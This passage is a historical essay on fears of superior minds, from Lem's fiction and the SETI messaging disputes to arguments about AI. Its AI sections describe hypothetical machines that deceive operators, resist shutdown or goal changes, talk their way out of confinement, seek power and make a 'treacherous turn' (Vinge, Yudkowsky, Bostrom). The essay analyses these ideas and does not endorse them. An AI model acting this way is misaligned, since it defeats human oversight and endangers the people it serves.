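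After the scientists on a research station bombard the ocean with X-rays, each wakes to find a visitor drawn from his memory. The psychologist Kris Kelvin gets his wife, Harey, who killed herself years earlier after he left her. She loves him, does not know what she is, and is in agony when she finds out. The ocean may have meant her as a gift, a punishment or an experiment, or it may have meant nothing. Moral distance or missing sympathy would explain what it did, but so would kindness, since a mind that knew nothing of grief might think it generous to return a dead wife.

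Lem gave a computer the same freedom from human motives in *Golem XIV* (1981). The American military builds a series of ever more intelligent machines to plan its wars. The fourteenth has no interest in American supremacy and would rather do philosophy. The army gives it up, and Golem lectures to scientists about humanity's shortcomings. Another machine of about the same ability will not talk to people at all. Golem has no human feelings, but it is no more dangerous than Čapek's unaltered robots, because it wants nothing that people have.

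This is a useful correction to Skynet, but it offers little reassurance, because people who cannot understand a mind cannot know that it will go on leaving them alone. Golem explains that it has to simplify itself to speak to its listeners, and that there may be minds as far above it as it is above them. One day it stops answering, and the scientists argue about where it has gone.

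## 1960 to 2015: scientists dispute whether advanced aliens would be kind

In 1960 the American astronomer Frank Drake spent about two weeks listening to two nearby stars with a radio telescope. The only promising signal came from a military aircraft, but Drake had begun the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), which gave astronomers a practical reason to ask how a superior mind would treat people. Their dispute concerns whether intelligence and goodness go together in minds that are not machines. Humans would not have instructed the aliens, so any kindness or cruelty would have developed on the aliens' own planet.

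### Sagan's survivors

The astronomer Carl Sagan made the best-known case that advanced aliens would be kind. In *The Search for Signals from Space*, Sagan (1993) noted that humans have existed for more than 20,000 centuries but have had radio for only about one. A civilisation slightly behind us would have no radio, so any we hear from is probably far ahead and must therefore have lived for a long time with technology that could have destroyed it. In *The Quest for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, a 1979 magazine essay, Sagan concluded that a single message from space would prove that a species can survive its "technological adolescence".

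In *Cosmos* (1980), Carl Sagan called it pointless to worry about the intentions of an advanced civilisation, because its long survival probably meant that its members had "learned to live with themselves and others". A line in his novel *Contact* (1985) gives the reason: aggressive civilisations almost always destroy themselves in the end.

Sagan argued that aggressive civilisations kill themselves off, so the ones left to talk to are peaceful. His argument doesn't rely on Kant's expectation that clear thinking would make minds virtuous. It could work even if the orthogonality thesis is true, meaning that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

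The argument is weakest at the words "and others". A species with nuclear weapons survives if its members stop using them on one another. They might stop because they have become gentle, but also because one empire has conquered all the rest, or because they agree about nearly everything, as Wells's Martians do. We could not infer from either of the last two explanations how they treat strangers. Huxley had thought self-restraint within a society could even strengthen it against outsiders. The restraint Sagan had in mind also develops between rivals who can retaliate, and people on Earth could not retaliate against a civilisation thousands of years ahead of them.

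Sagan's own words support this objection. In the television version of *Cosmos*, he listed aggression and hostility to outsiders separately among humanity's dangerous evolutionary baggage. A species could presumably lose the first and keep the second. By 1993 he was replying "Certainly" to the objection that advanced civilisations have always ruined slightly more backward ones. He added only that malevolent aliens could not discover us from our listening.

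A later form of the argument drew on the psychologist Steven Pinker's claim that humans are becoming less violent and more reasonable, which might lead one to expect advanced aliens to be more peaceful still. The researcher Peter Turchin also thought this argument had serious problems. He described one case of contact between human cultures as a massive "ethnocide", in which one culture almost completely replaced the other.

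Sagan's view has some support. Korhonen's *MAD with aliens* (2013) cites simulations in which cooperative civilisations tend to outcompete aggressive ones in the long run. But it also points out that inhibitions against killing would probably be weaker towards another species, citing our treatment of dolphins and chimpanzees. This is another example of moral distance, which long survival and cooperation among equals do not remove.

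Sagan did not want to send messages, at least not yet, because he thought humans were too young and backward and should listen instead. He saw little danger in listening, since anyone who disliked a message could ignore it. In *A for Andromeda*, by contrast, the government finds the message too useful to ignore.

### Ryle's protest

On 16 November 1974 the radio telescope at Arecibo in Puerto Rico beamed a coded picture towards M13, a cluster of about 300,000 stars. Scientific American's *The Arecibo Message, Earth's First Interstellar Transmission, Turns 50* calls the transmission humanity's first postcard to the stars. The picture included a human figure, the structure of DNA and a sketch of the solar system with Earth marked.

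The Independent reports that Martin Ryle, Britain's Astronomer Royal and a Nobel laureate, warned within days that any creatures who received such a message might be "malevolent or hungry", and that he asked the International Astronomical Union to ban further messages. *What If We Succeed* (Sullivan, 1979) adds that Ryle feared aliens might see the Earth as a new place to colonise and exploit.

The message Ryle protested was aimed at M13, which is 24,000 light-years away. A reply would take at least 48,000 years to arrive, and the signal would probably be too weak to detect by the time it reached M13. Sagan, whose university ran the telescope, said the message was a demonstration of radio technology, not a serious attempt at contact. But Ryle's complaint about procedure applied to any target. A few astronomers had announced Earth's position without asking anyone, and the next group might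 choose a closer star.

Ronald Bracewell, a radio astronomer at Stanford, thought it absurd to fear that aliens would exploit us. He argued that a civilisation able to cross interstellar distances could make its own protein and, if it wanted slaves, build them. This is a better answer to the fear of hungry aliens than to the fear of malevolent ones, since it shows only that aliens would have little to gain by robbing us.

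Others thought that aliens might harm us without meaning to. The Brookings Institution noted in a study for NASA that human societies sure of their place in the world had disintegrated after meeting unfamiliar ones. The Harvard biologist George Wald, another Nobel laureate, told a symposium in 1972 that he could imagine no nightmare as terrifying as communication with a superior technology. He feared that people would come to depend on others' achievements and stop valuing their own, much as Turing had thought that intelligent machines would humble us. Sullivan believed the stories of panic in 1938, but he didn't expect news of real aliens to cause another panic, because it would probably emerge slowly.

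### Hawking and Columbus

The physicist Stephen Hawking made the fear famous again in a 2010 television series. Centauri Dreams' *The Enigma of Contact* (2010) quotes his suggestion that aliens might have used up their own planet's resources and now live in massive ships, roaming and conquering whatever worlds they could reach. He compared their arrival to Columbus's arrival in America, which "didn't turn out very well for the Native Americans", and thought trying to make contact was "a little too risky". He repeated the comparison in 2016, according to National Geographic's *Stephen Hawking* (2018).

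Hawking's nomads have a motive to harm us because their goals differ from ours. They want the planet, and we are in the way. Korhonen doubts that they would bother. A crew that can survive a voyage between stars must already recycle almost everything it uses, and asteroids would be an easier source of material than an inhabited planet. An endlessly expanding civilisation might strip whole star systems anyway, but astronomers have seen no sign of one.

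The Columbus comparison has other faults. America was only a few weeks' sail from Spain, the Spanish wanted land, gold and labour that they could not produce at home, and diseases that nobody understood caused many of the deaths. The comparison is stronger as evidence about morality. The conquerors were Christians who had been taught to love their neighbours, and some of them, such as the friar Bartolomé de las Casas, protested on those grounds. Their protests led to new laws but did not stop the conquest. Sagan's argument assumes that a peaceful and principled civilisation would extend its principles to weaker strangers, but the Spanish mostly failed to extend theirs.

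Hawking and Sagan both drew on human history. Hawking said we "only have to look at ourselves" to see what intelligent life might become, while Sagan suggested in *Cosmos* that the fear of aliens might come from a guilty conscience about what we had done to others. Some critics have since said something similar about the fear of AI. Both men could be right, because a fear that comes from guilt may still be accurate. Both had only one intelligent species to generalise from. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity*, complained that many discussions assume whichever kind of contact fits the author's hopes and fears.

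### The quarrel of 2015

By then some people had begun sending messages to the stars without waiting for the question to be settled. In 1999 a team led by Alexander Zaitsev used a radar telescope at Evpatoria in Crimea to send a message to four nearby stars similar to the sun. Universe Today's *Who Speaks for Earth* says that the team did not consult other scientists in the field, and that members of the public paid to have their texts and pictures included. Further messages followed in 2001, 2003 and 2008. In *Messaging to Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, Zaitsev wrote that the purpose was to tell our neighbours "You are not alone!"

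In February 2015 the American Association for the Advancement of Science held a session in San Jose on whether to begin transmitting to aliens in earnest. Just before the session, a group of scientists and others published a statement against transmitting without a worldwide discussion first. Elon Musk and the science-fiction writer David Brin signed it, but Hawking did not. The Space Review's *Who speaks for Earth, and does it really matter* quotes the statement's central claim, that "it is impossible to predict whether ETI [extraterrestrial intelligence] will be benign or hostile". This position is more modest than Hawking's and easier to defend.

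Brin complained that people called the objectors paranoid and accused them of expecting an invasion of "slathering Cardassians", villains from *Star Trek*, which he said none of them had ever mentioned. In *Active SETI* (2015), he objected that supporters of sending messages to aliens assumed any alien society would be altruistic and had never let experts in anthropology, biology or history test that assumption. In HuffPost's *Sending Messages to ET*, another signatory objected that "Nobody elected us", a reason that would apply even if every alien were kind.

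Seth Shostak of the SETI Institute replied that the worry came too late, because television and radar signals had been leaking into space for decades. He granted that at 100 light-years these signals would be 100 to a million times too faint for our receivers. But human receivers become about 100 times more sensitive each century. At that rate, a civilisation one to three centuries ahead of us could detect the signals, and any civilisation able to threaten us would be at least that advanced.

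Brin thought Earth's radio leakage was far too weak for anyone to detect. If Shostak is right that aliens could detect it, a deliberate message adds little danger, but it may also add little except a sign that we would like a reply. Shostak's colleague Douglas Vakoch proposed using the Arecibo radio telescope to send messages to stars within about 80 light-years. Supporters of sending messages also pointed out that if every civilisation only listens, nobody will hear anything.

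Shostak's better point was about the consultation. He asked what would count as a reason to permit or forbid a message, and nobody had a good answer. The world rarely reaches a consensus, and discussion would not reveal what aliens are like. *Reworking the SETI Paradox* (2020), a later defence of sending messages, argues that until contact occurs, nobody can support the assumption of a predatory response. That is true, but the same applies to the assumption of a friendly response, and a mistake about predators could be impossible to correct.

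The Kimmela Center's *Active SETI We Are the Big Bad Aliens* (2015) replied that it was ironic for humans, of all species, to worry about aliens coming to destroy the Earth. *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program* (2022) says that invasion stories at least amplify these fears and that historical comparisons such as Hawking's also contribute to them. Neither observation shows that sending messages to aliens is safe.

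Transmissions continued after the statement. In October 2017, researchers near Tromsø in Norway aimed a radar telescope at a faint star in the constellation Canis Minor and sent a coded message three times, according to Universe Today's *Messaging to Extraterrestrial Intelligence*. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to look for alien technology, found there was still no policy to limit such messages. It also cites game theory for the view that an advanced civilisation does best to stay hidden.

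### The dark forest

The Chinese novelist Liu Cixin had turned that view into a story in *The Dark Forest* (2008), the second book of a trilogy about an alien invasion. Zhang (2024) sets out the reasoning in *The 'Three-Body Problem', the Imperative of Survival*. The character Luo Ji begins with two axioms: every civilisation needs above all to survive, and civilisations keep growing while the amount of matter in the universe stays the same. When two civilisations discover each other, neither can tell whether the other is benevolent, whether the other considers it benevolent, what the other thinks it thinks, and so on. Liu calls this the chain of suspicion.

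It matters more because the weaker side may not stay weak. Technology can advance suddenly, and news takes years to travel between stars, so a harmless neighbour may have become dangerous before anyone hears about it. Each civilisation therefore behaves like an armed hunter in a dark forest, who keeps quiet and shoots at any sign of life.

Luo Ji says that civilisations' moral systems make no difference. Even a kind civilisation has to shoot, because it can't prove its kindness or check anyone else's. None of the four explanations covers a hunter who has sympathy for strangers, counts them as equals and wants nothing they own, but still kills them out of fear. Liu shows humans doing this after five of their warships, with about 2,000 people on each, escape a lost battle. The commanders realise that their best chance of survival is to destroy the other ships, and one captain dies a few seconds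 before he would have fired first.

If Liu's reasoning is right, the oldest civilisations would be the ones that hid well and attacked early, the reverse of what Sagan argued. In a postscript quoted in Discover's *China's 'Dark Forest' Answer to 'Star Wars' Optimism*, Liu finds it strange that people who have destroyed other societies on Earth should expect "universal, noble, moral constraints" among the stars. He advises us to assume the worst of any aliens.

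Korhonen recalls that in 1954 an American military study group briefed President Eisenhower on a plan to start a war with the Soviet Union before it had enough thermonuclear weapons to be a serious threat. The reasoning was close to Luo Ji's, though on a smaller scale. The United States did not act on the plan, partly because some Soviet bombs would have got through and losing even one city seemed unacceptable.

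Korhonen thinks aliens would face the same difficulty. They might attack without malice, since a one-tonne probe at a tenth of the speed of light would hit with about twice the energy of the largest bomb ever exploded, and a nervous civilisation could see any starship as a weapon. But an attacker could never be sure of killing everyone. Survivors might retaliate, and witnesses would learn that the attacker was dangerous. Even a friendly message could be bait to see who attacks. Korhonen therefore regards sending messages as fairly low-risk and worries more about sending fast probes.

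The two axioms also imply less than Luo Ji suggests. In *Dark Forest Theory*, Changkun argues that they establish at most a pressure towards conflict, because trade, agreed boundaries or deterrence could keep the peace. Getting from that pressure to shooting on sight requires further conditions, including the chain of suspicion.

Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, modelled a civilisation that cannot be sure it has found all its neighbours. In one example, its known neighbour is certain to keep attacking, and each attack has a 99 percent chance of destroying it. Over three time steps, striking first gives it an expected 2.63 steps of survival, against 1.91 for doing nothing, provided nobody else intervenes. But an unseen civilisation might punish the strike, or help a civilisation that held back. Dam proved that striking is guaranteed to remain the better choice only if the chance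 of anyone unseen acting is no more than about 45 percent. For a civilisation that looks 200 steps ahead, the limit is about 4 percent. To be sure that striking is better, Liu's hunter would therefore need to know more about unseen civilisations than the novel allows. The result does not favour peace as such, because a policy of never striking is open to the same kind of doubt.

Zhang objects to how the trilogy sets morality against survival, with humane characters bringing disaster and ruthless ones saving the species. Liu built his fictional universe to work that way, so the trilogy isn't evidence that ours does.

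### The email

In May 2014, Hawking extended the comparison with aliens to AI in *Stephen Hawking*, an article in The Independent that he wrote with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. *Transcendence*, a film about a superhuman computer, was then in cinemas, and the four warned readers not to dismiss the idea as science fiction. They wrote that if a superior alien civilisation announced that it was coming within decades, people would hardly tell it to call on arrival and promise to "leave the lights on". Yet they thought people were treating AI more or less this way, since little serious research on its risks was under way outside a few non-profit institutes.

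Russell later shortened the joke. The Time article *Stuart Russell* retells the version in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), where the aliens email humanity that they will arrive in 30 to 50 years and get the automatic reply "Humanity is currently out of office."

Neither version assumes that the aliens are hostile. According to the 2014 article, AI could be the best thing ever to happen to humanity or the worst. The point is that it makes sense to start preparing early when something far more capable than people may be coming and nobody knows how it will behave. That seems right whether Sagan or Hawking was correct about aliens, but it does not settle how likely the bad outcome is or what the preparations should be. In *Intelligent Machines* (2015), the astrophysicist Mario Livio discussed Hawking's two warnings together and observed that, taken seriously, they could even imply that we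 should neither look for advanced aliens nor try to build superior machines. The email supports the much milder conclusion that people should prepare in advance.

Comparing AI to aliens is misleading about where the danger comes from. Aliens would arrive when they chose, with goals formed without any human involvement. People design AI systems and choose what to train them on. They can also test an early version, change it or decide not to build the next one, and the dark-forest hunter can do none of this. Russell, who uses the comparison, spent the first half of his career speeding up the development of AI, according to *Time*.

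Being made by people does not guarantee that an AI system is safe, as the inventors in Williamson's and Jones's stories discover. Some of what comforted astronomers about aliens also does not apply to AI. An AI system would not be light-years away, and it might be very powerful while it was still new, so no one could reason, as Sagan did about aliens, that it must have learned to live with others because it had survived for so long.

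## 1993 to 2014: the amoral mind becomes an argument about AI

The 2014 article that compared AI to arriving aliens did not explain why an advanced machine might harm anyone, but other writers had been working on that question for two decades. They argued that a machine with no cruelty, pride or fear, unlike the vengeful computers of films, could destroy humanity while pursuing a harmless-sounding goal.

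### Vinge's animals

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction writer, prepared the essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He used the word "singularity" for the point at which existing ideas about the future stop working. He thought science-fiction writers had been the first to feel its effects. They had once set their grandest stories millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable in the near future.

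Vinge quoted Good's passage on the ultraintelligent machine, including its condition about docility, but thought Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of "rabbits or robins or chimpanzees". He also doubted that anyone could lock it up. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. In a year, the masters would do only as much thinking as the prisoner does in about half a minute, and sooner or later the prisoner would offer them some "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. Vinge thought Asimov's laws were a wonderful dream, but he expected that rules strict enough to be safe would also make a machine less capable, so competitors would build the unrestricted kind.

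Like Wells, Vinge illustrated the moral distance between a superhuman mind and people by pointing to the different ways we treat animals. He suggested that extinction might not be the most frightening possibility. He also recalled a rule he attributed to Good, that you should treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you, and admitted that most of his friends didn't believe in it. Yet he thought a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced human one, because people evolved to see competition as deadly. His essay gives reasons to think that nobody could control a superhuman machine, but it leaves open what goals the machine would have.

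### Bug-eyed monsters

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), who worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in California, tried to approach that question without starting from people or animals. His chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" appeared in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* in 2008, two years after he drafted it.

Yudkowsky blamed anthropomorphism for many mistaken predictions about AI. People evolved to understand one another by imagining themselves in the other person's place, and they do the same with things that are not people. One of his examples from science fiction was the old pulp magazine covers that showed a giant insect carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive, took this for a fact about her, and probably never asked why an insect would find her attractive too. Another was *The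 Matrix* (1999), in which the computer program Agent Smith is expressionless until he tells a prisoner how much humanity disgusts him, and then his face shows disgust as a human face would.

He imagined the illustrator defending the cover by saying that the insect might notice that human skin is softer than a shell and use its advanced technology to change its own tastes. But an insect that likes hard shells has no reason to want to like soft skin. The same reply applies to anyone who hopes that a superintelligent machine will eventually reprogram itself to be kind.

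Yudkowsky also cited a 1996 study by the psychologists Barrett and Keil. Their subjects firmly believed that God could be in several places at once, but when they retold stories about God, they described someone who was in one place and did one thing at a time. Another group did the same, to a lesser degree, with stories about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer whose sensors covered the whole Earth. So people who sincerely agree that an AI is nothing like a person may still imagine it as a person when they think about what it will do.

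Yudkowsky offered a map of all possible minds in place of human nature. A tiny circle in one corner holds all humans, a slightly larger circle around it holds all biological life, and an AI could be anywhere on the rest of the map. Two AI systems might have less in common with each other than a person has with a petunia. *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, another of his essays, puts the number of possible minds at two to the power of a trillion, which makes it rash to claim that all of them, or none of them, would do a given thing.

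Engineers do not choose designs at random, so we cannot infer from the size of this map which minds people will build. Yudkowsky wanted engineers to work out how to build one particular system whose good effects they had sound reasons to expect, rather than try to predict what "AIs" in general would do.

He criticized pessimists as much as optimists. A superintelligence could make a cheesecake the size of a city, he wrote, but it won't unless it has a motive to. Someone who argues that an AI would wipe out humanity because it could is making the same mistake of ignoring motive.

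His chapter does include one story of how a machine might come to pursue the wrong goal. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had suggested training machines to recognise happiness in human faces and voices, and then making human happiness their goal. Yudkowsky objected that the trained machine might not distinguish a smiling person from a tiny picture of a smile, and that a powerful enough machine might then fill the galaxy with such pictures. Hibbard answered that Yudkowsky was relying on a comparison with a simple image classifier, and that the comparison did not apply in general to machines that learn from rewards. As with Williamson's humanoids, the makers in this story mean well, and the harm begins with faulty instructions.

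### Two theses

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), had already imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. A well-meaning team makes a mistake in designing its goals, and the superintelligence turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. In the same paper, Bostrom saw nothing implausible about a superintelligence that wanted only to serve humanity and had no wish to rebel. He concluded that people should build a superintelligence as soon as they could, though with great care, because it might protect them from other dangers.

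Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned the reasoning behind the example into two general claims. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". An agent's position on one axis does not fix its position on the other, so an agent with more or less any degree of intelligence could, at least in principle, have more or less any final goal. A final goal is something the agent wants for its own sake. Intelligence here means skill at predicting, planning and finding the means to an end, and does not include wisdom about which ends are worth having.

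The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple mind might be unable to hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

The instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain intermediate aims would improve an agent's chances of reaching its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The five aims Bostrom describes are staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

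The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had earlier called similar tendencies "drives", but Bostrom thought the word suggested an inner urge. He pointed out that most people have good reasons to fill in a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. In the same way, a machine could protect itself without fearing death. Kubrick had said that most computer theorists expected a clever enough machine to develop fear and hate, but Bostrom's argument did not require it to have either.

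The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible, while the convergence thesis is about what is likely, and only for agents that already have suitable goals and enough ability to pursue them. Neither implies that an AI system will harm anyone, and the paperclip example depends on several more premises.

### From paperclips to the end of the world

Suppose a company tells a superintelligent system to make as many paperclips as possible. The orthogonality thesis implies that such a machine could exist, but it does not show that anybody will build one. Bostrom also needs the premise that its makers fail to give it a better goal. He supports this mainly by arguing that a machine with a simple goal, such as counting paperclips, would be easier to build than one with complicated human values. That is plausible if programmers have to write the goal down, but less clear if a machine learns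 its goals from examples of human behaviour.

The goal must also be open-ended, and the machine can have no other goals. Even a modest concern for people might outweigh a few more paperclips. Bostrom considers whether a limit would help by imagining a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to check and recheck the count. But this assumes that checking doesn't interfere with any other goal. A machine that also had the goal of saving electricity would stop checking fairly soon.

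At first the machine behaves well. It runs an efficient factory, because this produces more paperclips than anything else it could do. Then it considers that the company could switch it off or give it a new goal. Either would mean fewer paperclips, so it has a reason to prevent both.

This step assumes that the goal stays fixed. Yudkowsky defended that premise by saying that he would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he does not now want people to die. Bostrom accepts some exceptions. An agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises, for example, so that others would trade with it. People also let their goals drift, and a couple may decide to have a child knowing that they will come to value it in a way they don't yet. In his 2003 paper he had limited the argument to a mind with one clearly identified top goal, and noted that people often have no such goal.

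To be dangerous, the machine must also be able to deceive its operators, invent new technology or take control of resources that belong to others. A machine that can only run a factory is harmless even if it wants to stay switched on. Good's intelligence explosion is one way a machine might become capable enough, and a reason to think this could happen quickly.

It must then have an advantage over everybody who would try to stop it. Bostrom acknowledges this, and makes his strongest claims about what he calls a singleton, an agent with no serious rivals. Expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that faces rivals of similar power or lacks the technology to acquire resources easily. A paperclip machine in that position might do best to obey the law, buy its steel and sell its paperclips.

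If all these premises hold, the machine has a use for everything on Earth, including people. Yudkowsky wrote that a paperclip maximiser does not hate you, but "you're made out of atoms that it can use" (quoted in Caplan, 2016). People might also try to interfere, which gives the machine a second reason to get rid of them. The economist Bryan Caplan answered Yudkowsky's premises one by one. He agreed that AI systems are not "automatically nice" but remained sceptical about the danger.

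Bostrom also argued that the machine will cooperate as long as cooperation serves its goal better than destroying the human species, and that its behaviour will change at once when this is no longer true. Years of good conduct would then be poor evidence of a good goal. He called this sudden change the "treacherous turn" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the argument to a much larger public. The possibility of such a turn makes the fear hard to test, because a dangerous machine and a safe one might behave identically until it was too late.

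Bostrom's example closely resembles Wiener's bottle factory, but Wiener's machine stops when the money runs out. Bostrom's machine understands that it might be stopped, and the convergence thesis explains why it would try to prevent that. It is an amoral mind in the strict sense. It gets its goal from faulty instructions and does harm because its goal differs from human goals.

### The Martians and the machine

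Wells and Bostrom both imagine intelligence without sympathy, but Wells described how sympathy was lost. His Martians may descend from beings similar to us, and their feelings disappeared along with the bodies that had produced them. Bostrom supposes that his machine never had any sympathy, since it has no parents and did not evolve in a group whose members needed one another.

For this reason Bostrom thought that an AI could be much less like us than an alien would be. An alien would have evolved, so it would probably care about food, temperature, injury and perhaps its young. If it came from a social species, it might also be loyal to its group and resent those who took more than their share. The Martians largely fit this description. They want food and a warmer planet, and they carry away the wreckage when one of them dies. On Yudkowsky's map of possible minds, they would be close to us.

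Bostrom therefore has to explain only why nobody managed to give a machine sympathy, whereas Wells had to explain how a species could lose it, and did not quite succeed. Bostrom also has an answer to Čapek, whose unaltered robots have no motive to be selfish. If the convergence thesis is right, almost any open-ended goal would give them such a motive.

Wells had better evidence than Bostrom. He could point to Tasmania, where human beings had done much the same as his Martians. Bostrom had no superintelligence to observe when he published his theses, so he could offer only an argument about how one might reason.

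Bostrom's machine is also less likely than Stapledon's Great Brains to do something about its own limitations. The Great Brains made a better species to replace them because this served their search for knowledge. A paperclip maximiser that realised it was blind to most of what is valuable would do nothing about it, since better values would not produce more paperclips.

### Would it know better?

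Kant would probably have replied that a mind that could reason well enough to rebuild the solar system would also see that paperclips are not worth a single life. Some philosophers today make a similar objection based on moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks about them. They argue that if reasoning can discover moral truths, a superintelligence should discover them before we do. Bostrom himself wrote in 2003 that a superintelligence could surpass people in moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of working out correct answers.

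A mind could discover a moral truth without acting on it, so the objection needs a premise linking the two. Dung discusses a version by Olle Häggström in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that adds moral internalism. Strong internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something must be motivated to do it. If moral realism and strong internalism are both true, and moral truths can be known, then a superintelligence would know what is right and want to do it.

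In a 2020 survey of philosophers that Dung cites, about 65 percent of those who work on the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 percent accepted or leaned towards internalism. But the objection needs both views, and Dung thinks realists are less likely than others to be internalists. Based on the percentages alone, as few as about 7 percent could hold both. Many internalists also accept only a weaker version, in which the motivation depends on being psychologically normal or can give way to stronger motives. A paperclip machine could easily lack a normal psychology or have stronger motives.

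Dung's main reply works even against the strong version. He imagines a professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent papers about duty but feels no inclination to do his own. Internalists accept that such a person could exist, but say that he uses moral words without really meaning them and so isn't making sincere moral judgements. Dung finds this "not comforting", because a superintelligence could be insincere in the same way, stating that killing is wrong and then turning everyone into paperclips.

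Bostrom also defended his thesis by drawing on the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, no amount of moral knowledge would change the machine's goals. But Bostrom did not want to depend on Hume, so he also pointed out that his thesis is about intelligence, not rationality in a fuller sense. He borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on a Wednesday. Such a man may well be irrational, but he could still plan brilliantly. Likewise, even if a moral realist is right that no fully rational mind would kill people for paperclips, an irrational machine that did so would be just as dangerous.

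Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2022) object that the argument for disaster uses "intelligence" in two senses. They argue that a machine must be intelligent in a broad sense for people to lose control of it, while the orthogonality thesis is about the narrower skill of reaching given goals. If a machine can think well about everything, it can also ask whether paperclips are worth making. Dung agrees that it could ask this, but replies that it would have no reason to change its goal, because any change would be for the worse when judged by that goal.

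These replies defeat the claim that a superintelligence must be good, but they are less effective against the claim that it probably would be. The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that learning to respond to moral facts and learning to respond to other facts may depend on each other, citing the mental deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If so, a machine that developed general intelligence would tend to develop a moral sense in the process. Dung answers that a machine can understand morality without caring about it. But responding properly to someone's suffering may involve caring about it as well as noticing it, and if noticing and caring develop together, Dung's distinction matters less.

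Dung offers some evidence from existing machines. In reinforcement learning, developers train a system by rewarding some results, and they can reward almost anything. Some systems that play video games have learned to collect points by moving in circles forever, with great skill but no regard for the purpose of the game. In these systems, skill and goals seem to be separate. Dung admits that this may not hold for a system that can handle a wide range of real-world tasks, since perhaps only some kinds of reward could produce one.

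### The dispute since 2025

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, a paper from August 2026, calls the paperclip disaster highly unrealistic because the scenario treats intelligence and values as wholly independent. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved to keep organisms alive, so what an animal learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. On this view, no mind first becomes intelligent and then receives a goal from outside.

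This is a serious objection to the idea that a machine could have just any goal, and it fits how living things develop. But it is less reassuring than it seems, because a tiger's intelligence also serves the tiger's needs, which do not include our safety. Wells started from the same evolutionary premise when he imagined the Martians. The objection would be more reassuring if it showed that intelligence brings concern for others, or that AI systems acquire their values from us.

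*Against Coercion* (2026) returns to moral realism but claims less for it than earlier arguments did. It argues that if moral truths are real in the way that mathematical truths are, there is a decent chance that people and AI systems will come to agree about them. It does not promise this, because nobody is sure what the moral truths are or how to find them. It also points out that an AI that came to accept these truths would follow them whether or not its designers wanted it to, and would side against us if our own values turned out to be mistaken. The *Spectator* writer of 1897 had much the same worry about Martians whose excellent character obliged them to take charge.

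On the other side, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a cautious form of Bostrom's argument. It takes the orthogonality thesis to mean that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have any particular goal, such as human welfare or a dislike of power. If most possible goals would lead an agent to seek power, nobody should be extremely confident, before releasing a new system, that it won't. The paper argues that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but that it may not help much with prediction, because people often cannot tell which of two options gives an agent more power until they know what it wants. The claim is more informative about an agent that has a good chance of gaining almost complete power, so a great deal again depends on whether anyone could stop it.

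Many people outside philosophy may still expect what Kant expected. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), describe an unspoken assumption that AI systems will become safer and more moral as they perform better. The orthogonality thesis is a good reason not to rely on that assumption, even for readers who find the paperclip machine far-fetched or suspect that it reflects its inventors' outlook.

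## 2015 to 2026: is the fear a projection?

Some critics of the paperclip argument say that the people it convinces are projecting, or attributing their own conduct or wishes to another being. Since 2015, these critics have proposed dominant men, colonial powers, slaveholders and technology companies as the real model for the amoral machine.

Each of these charges makes two claims, that the fear has a particular source and that it is mistaken, and evidence for the first does not establish the second. Uncanny Magazine's *Please Be Kind to the Singularity* compares talk of machines turning on their makers with Thomas Jefferson's rationalisation of slavery. Jefferson wrote in 1820 that Americans had the wolf by the ear and could neither hold him nor safely let him go. This fear reflected what slaveholders had done, but it also had some basis, since enslaved people in Haiti had won their independence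 sixteen years earlier. The fear's origin mattered more for deciding how to respond to it. Slaveholders tightened their control over people who had a just grievance and wanted to be free. A paperclip machine has no grievance, so freeing it would not make anyone safer.

### Dominant men

In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) argued that stories of AI disaster project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He defined intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and said the goal itself comes from elsewhere. Despots want to dominate, he argued, because natural selection shaped human brains that way. He found it telling that so few technology prophets imagined AI developing along female lines, able to solve problems but with no desire to rule or to kill innocents.

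Pinker's description fits much fiction, including Čapek's Radius, who wants to be master over people. It doesn't fit Bostrom, who also separates intelligence from goals and whose instrumental convergence thesis doesn't depend on an AI wanting to dominate anyone. Readers of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* complained that Pinker had argued about AI for years without showing familiarity with the idea.

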